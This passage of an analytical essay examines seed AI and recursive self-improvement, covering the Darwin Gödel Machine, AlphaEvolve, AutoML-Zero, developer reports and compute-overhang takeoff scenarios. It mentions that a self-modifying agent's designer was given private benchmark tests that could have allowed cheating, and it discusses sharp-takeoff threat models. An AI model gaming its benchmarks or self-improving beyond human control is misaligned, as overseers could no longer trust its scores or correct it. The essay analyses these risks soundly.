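| Gödel machine | A solver, a proof searcher and axioms about itself and its world | Longer searches for proofs | Finding the first useful proof | An optimality theorem, but no implementation by 2013 |
| AERA | Commands, goals, first models and a learning architecture | More events and models considered at once | Experience and hidden causes | Two conversation tasks, with no errors that its developers could find |

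The Gödel machine shows most clearly that a short seed can still be sophisticated. Its code could be fairly compact, but its builders would need an exact description of its hardware, its goals and what they know about its environment. AERA's builders needed to know much less about conversation, because the program could learn from people who were already good at it.

### Is a mind's power in its architecture or its content?

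Lenat concluded from his work on EURISKO that programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He therefore began Cyc, in the hope that a program with enough hand-entered knowledge could eventually read and learn for itself. The economist Robin Hanson approved of this reasoning in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought that architecture was overrated and that a mind's power comes mostly from a large store of good content (knowledge, skills and specialised methods). Yudkowsky thought that a few insights about architecture could matter far more, because a mind with the right architecture could acquire the content for itself.

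Human history can support either position. Chimpanzees can't acquire our knowledge however long we teach them, which suggests that some difference in brain architecture is essential. But people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before they invented writing, so the architecture seems to have been of limited use until knowledge accumulated.

If Yudkowsky was right, a small team might write a compact seed program that outgrows everyone else's, and plentiful hardware would help it absorb the world's knowledge quickly. If Hanson was right, the same program would have too little knowledge to improve itself much. It would need content that many other people and companies had spent years producing, and they could use that content to improve their own AIs too. Extra hardware might help it learn from existing content, but wouldn't help much where the content didn't exist yet.

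In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed what people had learned over centuries. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, whereas their dispute was about whether one architecture could bring large gains across a wide range of tasks. That was a good reply at the time, but it is weaker now that a single design, the transformer, has worked well for language, programming, mathematics and images.

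However, language models also support Hanson's view that content matters, because unlike AlphaGo Zero, they depend on human writing. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how an AI would get its content, since a general learning method succeeded where Cyc's hand-entered facts did not, but Hanson was closer about how much content it would need.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much hardware powerful AI would need. Yudkowsky had suggested that a human-level mind could run on an ordinary 2008 computer. Hanson expected powerful AI to need far more, and could later point to programs such as Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which ran on a supercomputer.

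People who revisited the debate in 2023 disagreed about whether Yudkowsky or Hanson had done better. By then a laptop could run a fairly capable language model. Yudkowsky's defenders took this to show that thinking takes little computing power and that only finding the right algorithm, including the weights, takes a lot. Hanson's defenders answered that these small models were much worse than the largest ones, couldn't keep learning over the long term, and ran on computers fifteen years newer than those Yudkowsky had in mind.

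Hanson's defenders have the better case on whose forecast was more accurate. One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that the size of language models is not evidence of how small a deliberately designed mind could be. The objection is fair, but it shows only that Yudkowsky's claim is untested.

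## In today's self-improving systems, where does the sophistication lie?

To build EURISKO, Lenat had to design, among other things, a special language for its rules. The builder of a self-improving program today can instead write a short scaffold that calls a trained model that can already program. Whether the result counts as a crude seed depends on whether one includes the model.

### AutoML-Zero and the search from nothing

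*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program had three functions, to set up its memory, make predictions and learn from the correct answers. The search could fill these functions from a set of 65 operations at roughly the level of high-school mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

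The search worked by evolution. It repeatedly picked ten programs at random from a population, copied the best of them, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program. A change might insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole function or alter one argument.

Random search did badly even on easy problems. For data with a simple linear pattern, only about one random program in 10^7 beat a hand-designed method, even though the researchers had limited the programs to the operations needed. That is about 23 bits of design, in the terms used earlier. Evolution was five times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. On data from a small neural network, random search found nothing. When programs had to handle 100 such tasks at once, evolution rediscovered both the two-layer network and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's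 weights.

Real and colleagues ran their main experiment on small image-recognition tasks, using 10,000 processes. Runs lasted five days, and each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, or about 9 to 43 trillion in total. The best evolved algorithm told pairs of objects apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method.

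This is about as close as anyone has come to replacing the design of a learning algorithm with computation. But the search replaced only a modest amount of design, because two-layer networks were decades old by 2020. The programs couldn't express convolution, and they couldn't contain loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. The researchers also did a lot of design work on the search itself. They made it about four times faster by detecting equivalent programs, and another five times faster by giving up early on weak candidates.

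AutoML-Zero wasn't a seed AI either, since the algorithms it found never took over the search for better ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The program is a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold that lets the model read, write and run code. The scaffold is also code, so the agent can edit it.

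The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only replace a whole file at a time. From there the loop ran as follows:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working children have a worse one.
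2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's records from a task it attempted, and have it propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The team ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python software projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

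The agents discovered sensible engineering improvements without anyone having to write them in. They learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best attempt. Any experienced builder of coding agents would recognise these ideas.

The weights of the language models never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the modifications in both experiments. It also did the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's smaller o3-mini did the Polyglot tasks. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training code, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much computation. The agents also couldn't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmarks.

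Some of the design was in the instructions to o1, such as that new tools should work on any software project and that the agent's code should avoid open-ended loops. The instructions also included the benchmark's private tests, which would have let o1 suggest ways to cheat. The team looked through the changes and found no sign of answers written into the code.

### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

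An agent that edits its own scaffold might score higher only because a language model is good at editing scaffolds. To separate this effect from gains that come from the agent getting better at making edits, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, including those to its descendants. They also tried a version without an archive, which always built on the latest working agent, and a greedy version, which always built on the best one.

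| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On both benchmarks, about 60% of the gain was available without any self-improvement. Letting improved agents make the next changes added the rest, 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. About 51% of the agents produced by the full method could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes. This is evidence of recursion, because the later agents were better at modifying agents.

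However, the comparison wasn't equal in cost, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of the version with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000. Spending the other $12,000 on the cheaper version might have narrowed the gap, but Zhang and colleagues report that this version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the extra money wouldn't have closed it. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%, so at least the Polyglot result doesn't look like luck.

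The archive mattered more than self-improvement did. Without it, a single bad modification could spoil every later agent. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, and a method that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both. More computing power helps because it lets the system keep and test many unpromising lineages.

The team also put other models into the first and best scaffolds. The results show how much of each score depended on the model.

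| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold raised the score to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score after the full self-improvement run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold added only about one point. Most of the changes found during the run apparently compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

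This result also complicates the claim of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at modifying itself. But Claude made the modifications in the Polyglot experiment, and the evolved scaffold hardly improved Claude's score on Polyglot. The scaffold may still have made Claude better at editing a large program, which Polyglot's short exercises barely test.

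The results on SWE-bench are nearly the opposite. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the crude scaffold, but it gained 40 points from the evolved scaffold, while o3-mini gained only 10. The scaffold and the model were complements on this benchmark, and a builder with a strong model and a poor editing tool would have wasted most of the model's ability. Improving the scaffold is clearly worthwhile, but the size of the gain depends on the model.

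### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses similar machinery to improve other programs. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The starting program can be rudimentary, with functions that just return a constant.

AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks a promising program from its database, along with some others as sources of ideas, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the result, and the new program goes into the database. At the time, the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve could improve its own prompts but did not change the models' weights.

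AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Several other results concerned Google's own computers. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That code must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%.

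Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training. The process is a loop, but it is slow and involves people. Engineers chose the problem, deployed the new code and trained the next model, which could then drive AlphaEvolve. How far such gains can build on each other is a question about self-improvement on fixed hardware.

The AlphaEvolve team tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. Performance fell when they used only a small model, left background information out of the prompts, allowed changes to only one function, or kept returning to the initial program rather than building on earlier successes. They published the results as curves and didn't rank the parts, but they reported that AlphaEvolve improves as the underlying model does.

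Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, supports the same conclusion. FunSearch used small models trained only on code and got no benefit from larger ones, and it needed millions of proposals where AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A thousandfold reduction equals about 10 bits of guidance, though some of the reduction comes from richer prompts and from evaluators that return more information. Part of the saving is also used up by longer tests, since AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. At that rate, testing a few thousand candidates would take several hundred thousand hours.

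### What the user still has to supply

The evaluator is as much a part of the seed as the scaffold. In mathematics it can be a few lines of code that check a construction and return its size. In other cases, writing the evaluator is most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing what the program did.

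Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* likewise warns that AlphaEvolve doesn't start from a plain-language description or broken code. The model, however, is now just a setting. The *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists models up to Gemini 4, and a user can combine two of them by typing their names and the share of the work each should do. Someone who selects a new model this way gets a more capable system without designing anything, because the design work went into the model.

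The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Starting program | Trained model | Computing used | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Empty functions in a fixed frame | None | 10,000 processes, with runs of five days | A learning algorithm |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent with two tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1 | About $22,000 and two weeks for a SWE-bench run | Its own tools, prompts and way of working |
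| AlphaEvolve | The user's program, which can be rudimentary | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Thousands of proposals, with up to about 100 hours to test each | The marked parts of the user's program, and its own prompts |

### Successors, and agents that edit training code

Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents (2026) can also edit its own self-modification procedure, and its gains carried over between different kinds of task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems based on the same idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all of its descendants, which makes sense because the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had some poor ancestors. Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while working on a task.

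Once the idea behind AlphaEvolve was public, other groups soon wrote open versions of it. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and did well with models whose weights anyone can download. This suggests that the scaffold was easier to obtain than the underlying model, since few of these groups could have trained Gemini.

By 2026, agents were also editing code that trains neural networks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several examples. In Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and gets a score for each version. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents searched for faster ways to train a model to the level of GPT-2 and beat the human record they started from. PostTrainBench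 gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models with further training. AIDE2 instead uses an outer loop to improve the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter.

In the examples where agents train small models, the model being trained is much smaller than the one running the agent. An agent that finds a better way to train a GPT-2-sized network has not improved itself unless the discovery also works at its own scale and somebody pays for a training run that uses it. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, as the record of algorithmic progress showed. In July 2026, OpenAI announced something closer to self-improvement. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document released with the models doesn't mention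 this contribution.

### Should one count the weights?

These systems fit two very different answers to the question of whether computing power has made seed AIs cruder.

On one reading, self-improving systems now need less sophistication at the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a short prompt and two tools, whereas EURISKO needed Lenat to enter concepts and prune its rules by hand. EURISKO's changes to its own control procedure always introduced bugs, but about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's modifications left an agent that could still edit code. Nobody had to write rules for what makes a good change to a Python program, because the trained model already knew how to program.

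On the other reading, the sophistication has only moved from the scaffold to the model. The short scaffold is useless without the model, which is the product of a huge training run on text and code that millions of people wrote. AutoML-Zero, which had no such model, searched through trillions of programs to reach a two-layer network. With a trained model, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals to improve on existing solutions to problems that experts have studied for decades. The two systems searched for different things, so the ratio between those numbers doesn't measure anything precisely, but the trained model plainly replaces most of the brute-force search that would otherwise be needed.

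The size of a self-improving system depends heavily on whether one counts the model's weights or only the scaffold. Suppose the scaffold takes up 50 kilobytes and the model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each. (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the models in these experiments, so these numbers are only illustrative.) The weights then take up 200 gigabytes, four million times as much as the scaffold and about 260 times as much as the human genome.

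Levin complexity gives a way to test the objection that the weights aren't design, since a short training program produces them automatically. It adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP adds only about 83 bits. The rest must come from the training program and its data, which would be 80 trillion bits for ten terabytes of text. Listing the weights directly would take only 1.6 trillion bits, but even compared with that, the computation accounts for almost none of the model's complexity by this measure.

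This overstates the sophistication a seed needs. Many different sets of weights would work equally well, and much of what a language model stores is about cooking, football and other subjects that have little to do with improving AI. Still, nobody has shown how to make a model that can edit its own scaffold without training it on a large amount of human writing.

The first reading is right about how much builders have to understand. They no longer need a theory of how to discover heuristics or represent programs, because computing power lets them absorb existing design from text that people had already written for other reasons. The second is right about starting ability, since all the successful systems of 2025 began with a model that was already a competent programmer. That is far more than the "minimal intelligence" that LessWrong's definition of a seed AI allows.

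AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications is an important exception. No human text contained it, so AlphaEvolve must have produced it with its model, its evaluator and more computation. Computation can therefore produce new designs, as well as absorb existing ones, where builders can write a reliable test. Whether that is enough for a seed AI depends on how much of AI research has such a test.

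### What developers report about their own research

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much their models contribute to building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point yet, but that the trend is in that direction, given enough compute.

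Claude reportedly writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own codebase. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, a fairly sceptical news report, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The share measures who wrote the code, which may be a poor guide to who decided what to write. If Claude writes 300 lines from an engineer's one-sentence description of a change, the idea may still be entirely the engineer's.

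Anthropic also reports that its models could speed up a piece of code that trains an AI model by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and about 52 in April 2026. That's a remarkable improvement in eleven months, and the test has an objective score. But the factor depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, and experts have already done a lot of work on a company's main training code. By comparison, when AlphaEvolve improved one well-tuned part of Gemini's training by 23%, the whole training run became 1% shorter.

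In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant because it concerns who directs the work, but it is also much less objective. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the rise comes from changes in Claude and how much from changes in what Anthropic assigns to it.

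In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

None of these companies claims that its models can run the whole cycle alone. Each has commercial reasons to present its models as capable, and may have reasons to present them as controllable. The companies' figures are most convincing for tasks that someone has already defined.

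### Can agents do research that nobody has defined for them?

Kirgis and colleagues tested the other part of research. They gave an agent the central questions of two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to be reliable.

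The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the internet. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

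The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors', but abandoned them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of review, and it identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

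Both agents lacked the judgement to tell whether an idea had failed or had only been tested poorly, and that judgement has to come from the model or a better scaffold. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain their failures, since both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They could check how much money and time remained, but they didn't seem to understand what that allowed them to do.

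Running many agents at once might help if something could reliably pick out the best result. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a model that can judge research might be used to train better researchers. But their reviewing tool was given only bad papers and rejected all of them, so nobody knows whether it would accept a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one model. It could still go out of date quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

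The developers' figures and these rejections are compatible, because an agent can write most of a company's code and make training code many times faster while still being poor at deciding which question to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a score that somebody has already specified. If most of it is raising scores, a seed could improve substantially with today's models and a large supply of tests. If the rare major ideas matter most, as the history of the transformer suggests, today's agents still depend on people to produce them, which is the part of the work that hardware has been least able to replace.

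## Does spare hardware make the takeoff sharper?

If somebody builds a seed AI that no longer needs people for the major ideas, how quickly it pulls ahead may depend on how much hardware is available to run it. The best-known argument on this point links how sharp a takeoff is to when it happens.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) starts from a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and others had made in various forms. In this forecast, processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI will follow within about two decades more, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, adds the premise that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which he found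 moderately plausible because a skilled AI can be copied and run fast. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to working software, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program it.

Shulman and Sandberg asked what kind of takeoff to expect if the critics are right, and what kind if they are wrong:

1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with its hardware, which can make it faster, larger or more numerous. More effective intelligence means a bigger and faster explosion.
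2. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as researchers can afford a computer that can run it. That computer will be one of the largest in the world, so there will be little left over for more copies, and the AI can grow only as fast as the hardware supply.
3. If software is the limit, hardware will pass the level required and keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will be enough hardware for many copies, or for much faster ones.
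4. An early takeoff will therefore begin gradually, at about the pace of Moore's law, while a late one will be sharp.

Suppose a computer that can run one human-level AI costs $1 billion when it can first be built, and the price halves every two years. If the software is ready by then, a project with $1 billion can run one copy at first and two copies two years later. If the software takes another 20 years, the same budget can run 1,024 copies on the first day. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

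He thought a sharp takeoff would be dangerous because society would be unprepared and have little time to make the AIs docile. The obvious remedies were to speed up work on software, so that AI arrives before much spare hardware builds up, or to slow Moore's law, which he doubted anyone would want. He also considered emulating human brains first, but an emulation that had to wait for advances in neuroscience could arrive with the same overhang.

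The third step has a problem. If software is late because adding researchers barely speeds up insights and experiments, a million copies of an AI researcher would face the same difficulty. Faster copies would partly avoid it because they would finish chains of reasoning sooner, but they would still have to wait for their experiments. A late takeoff could still be sharp if research becomes easier to divide up after the last big insight, but that claim needs a separate argument.

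The early branch may also be less gradual than they expected, because the hardware supply can grow much faster than Moore's law. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 1,000 between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or about 5 a year. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 4 or 5 over the whole period. Chip companies were already making nearly 100 million graphics processors (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games, and could redirect their factories to AI. The newsletter calls this an overhang of untapped potential. Exploiting this large overhang still took more than four years, because companies had to make the chips and build data centres for them.

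### Room inside an inefficient seed

Yudkowsky's 1998 essay contains a case that Shulman and Sandberg's scheme leaves out. His crude seed AI, which needs a hundred times the brain's computing power, arrives as soon as the hardware allows and uses all of it. Once the AI becomes efficient, it frees nearly all of that computing power. The takeoff can be both early and sharp because the program's initial inefficiency provides the overhang.

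Yudkowsky imagined that an inefficient seed AI might take up a tenth of the worldwide internet and still run at "glacial speeds". He expected it to hit a bottleneck and then improve suddenly. He guessed that an efficient seed, with no such waste to remove, would be stuck for ten years at most.

How sharp the takeoff is depends on how fast the seed AI can make itself more efficient. Human researchers have improved the efficiency of AI methods by perhaps 3 to 10 times a year, and at those rates a hundredfold gain takes between two and four years. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. To do it in months, a slow and crude program would have to be several times better at improving efficiency than the whole field is today, or get better at it very quickly as it went along. Yudkowsky's case shows that a takeoff won't necessarily be gradual just because the AI already uses all of its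 hardware, but it doesn't show that a sharp takeoff is likely.

### How many copies can a training cluster run?

In their second step, Shulman and Sandberg assume that running the first human-level AI takes about as much hardware as anyone can afford. This made sense for a program that people write by hand. But devrandom pointed out that an AI that learns needs far more computation for training than for running one copy. Even a project that needs all its hardware for training therefore ends up with much more than it needs to run one copy.

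A training run that uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs a cluster that delivers about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Suppose the finished model needs 10^12 FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people normally talk, it uses 10^13 FLOP/s. The same cluster can then run about 6.4 million copies.

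The size of the model makes surprisingly little difference to this number. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight to produce a token and six per weight to learn from one. A larger model makes both more expensive in the same proportion, so the weights cancel out:

copies = 3 × (tokens in the training data) / (tokens one copy produces during the training period)

In the example, the model has 500 billion active weights and trains on about 170 trillion tokens, while one copy working for 90 days produces about 78 million tokens. The spare hardware exists because training the model takes far more text than one copy could write in the same time. The spare hardware would disappear only if AIs could learn from about as little text as people do.

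Developers have also had a reason to make the ratio larger. A smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run, which matters when it has many users. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs a chip company, suggests that developers may now train models 100 times beyond the point that would be best if only the cost of training mattered. He attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Developers must run many copies of the model to produce those attempts, so they need hardware for running copies before training is finished.

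A training run also doesn't usually occupy all of the developer's hardware. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. Josh You thought this would be "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them to run experiments and serve customers.

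### What the number leaves out

Six million is an upper estimate under these assumptions, partly because running a model uses hardware less efficiently than training it. In training, a chip can process many tokens at once. A running copy has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each one. Operators avoid much of this inefficiency by running many copies together, so that they can all use the weights from a single fetch, but each copy also has its own record of the text so far, which takes longer to fetch as it grows.

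An executive at Ciena claims in City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert* that GPUs spend half their time waiting for data. Ciena sells network equipment, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if he is right, we shouldn't simply halve the number of copies, because the 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is what the cluster delivered in training, after any such delays. Only additional losses in running the model would reduce the number.

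Long reasoning also reduces the useful work each copy can do, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a short answer. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports an industry analyst's point that agents call a model repeatedly for a single task. If a copy needs ten tokens of reasoning for each token of useful work, then ten copies do the work that the simple calculation assigns to one. The table applies illustrative discounts one after another.

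| Assumption | Equivalent copies |
|---|---|
| As efficient as training | 6.4 million |
| Running the model is 5 times less efficient | 1.3 million |
| Each task also takes 10 times as many tokens | 130,000 |
| Half of the cluster serves customers | 64,000 |

Even the number of copies in the last row is many times the research staff of any AI company. The discounts would have to cut the 6.4 million copies by a combined factor of more than 100,000 to leave a few dozen, which is closer to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind for the hardware-limited case.

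A harder objection is that running more copies of an AI doesn't make it more capable. If one copy can't tell a failed idea from a badly tested one, a thousand copies will probably make the same mistake, since they have the same weights. Even when each copy does its job well, adding more brings diminishing returns. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) estimates that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay, 15 times the going rate. But the post also acknowledges that with 10 million extra engineers, each would probably be worth less.

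The calculation also makes the transition from no human-level AIs to six million look more abrupt than it would be. The same cluster could already run millions of copies of the previous model, which may have been only slightly worse. The new model improves the quality of the copies, and how much this matters depends on how much better it is than the last one. The spare hardware would produce a sharp change if the new model crossed some threshold, such as being able to do AI research without people, that its predecessor had fallen well short of. If models approach that threshold in small steps, the hardware will already be doing most of the same work before any of them reaches it.

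The hardware isn't idle, either. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the price of a one-year H100 rental rose by 60% in the year to October 2026. But Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic was handing back rented chips and SpaceX had cut its rents by more than a quarter, which suggests that demand had weakened. In either case, AI Impacts' definition of an overhang requires only that people could divert the hardware, and a developer who thought its new model could improve itself would have a strong incentive to divert it. Customers would notice, though, and the developer would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

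Shulman and Sandberg's claim that early AI would mean a gradual takeoff no longer holds for AIs that need a lot of training, because a shortage of compute can delay the first human-level AI and still leave enough hardware to run many copies when it arrives. Their claim that late AI would mean a sharp takeoff holds up better, because decades of extra hardware would add to whatever the training run freed up.

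### Would a pause in training create an overhang?

People have used similar reasoning to argue against pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) sets out the concern with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep getting better during the ban. When it ends, developers can immediately train models with much more compute than before, and capabilities rise quickly towards the old trend. Safety researchers and everyone else then have less time with each new generation of models than they would have had without a pause.

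Ho and colleagues' equation for capability gives a rough estimate of the jump's size. In their data, the most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, and multiplying training compute by *F* added 0.168 × ln(*F*). According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's post, AI laboratories' compute triples every year. If it kept tripling through a three-year pause, developers would have 27 times as much at the end, which would add another 0.55 units. The stockpile would therefore provide about one year of ordinary progress after a three-year pause, and the one-to-three ratio holds for a pause of any length. That progress would come within a single training run, perhaps three months, so for a while capabilities would improve about four times as fast as usual. They would still be two years behind where they would have been without a pause.

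The stockpile adds so little capability because each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues from this that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, getting the compute back would gain them less than one might expect.

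Algorithms matter more than chips here. If researchers kept finding better methods at the usual rate during the three years, they would add about 0.9 units, making the combined jump worth about 2.6 years of progress. A ban on large training runs alone could then end in a very sharp catch-up, while a ban that also stopped research on algorithms would end in a much smaller one. The jump after a ban on training alone would probably fall between these two cases because, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggested, it may take large experiments to reveal which ideas are most valuable. All of these numbers depend on the uncertain 0.168, and none accounts for AI that speeds up AI research.

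A ban on better models might also keep chips from accumulating. AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips, so AI Impacts expects a ban to slow their development. Data center construction also depends heavily on expected revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the November 2026 stock-market crash to a growing recognition that AI wouldn't earn enough to justify the investment. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A ban would presumably lower investors' expectations further.

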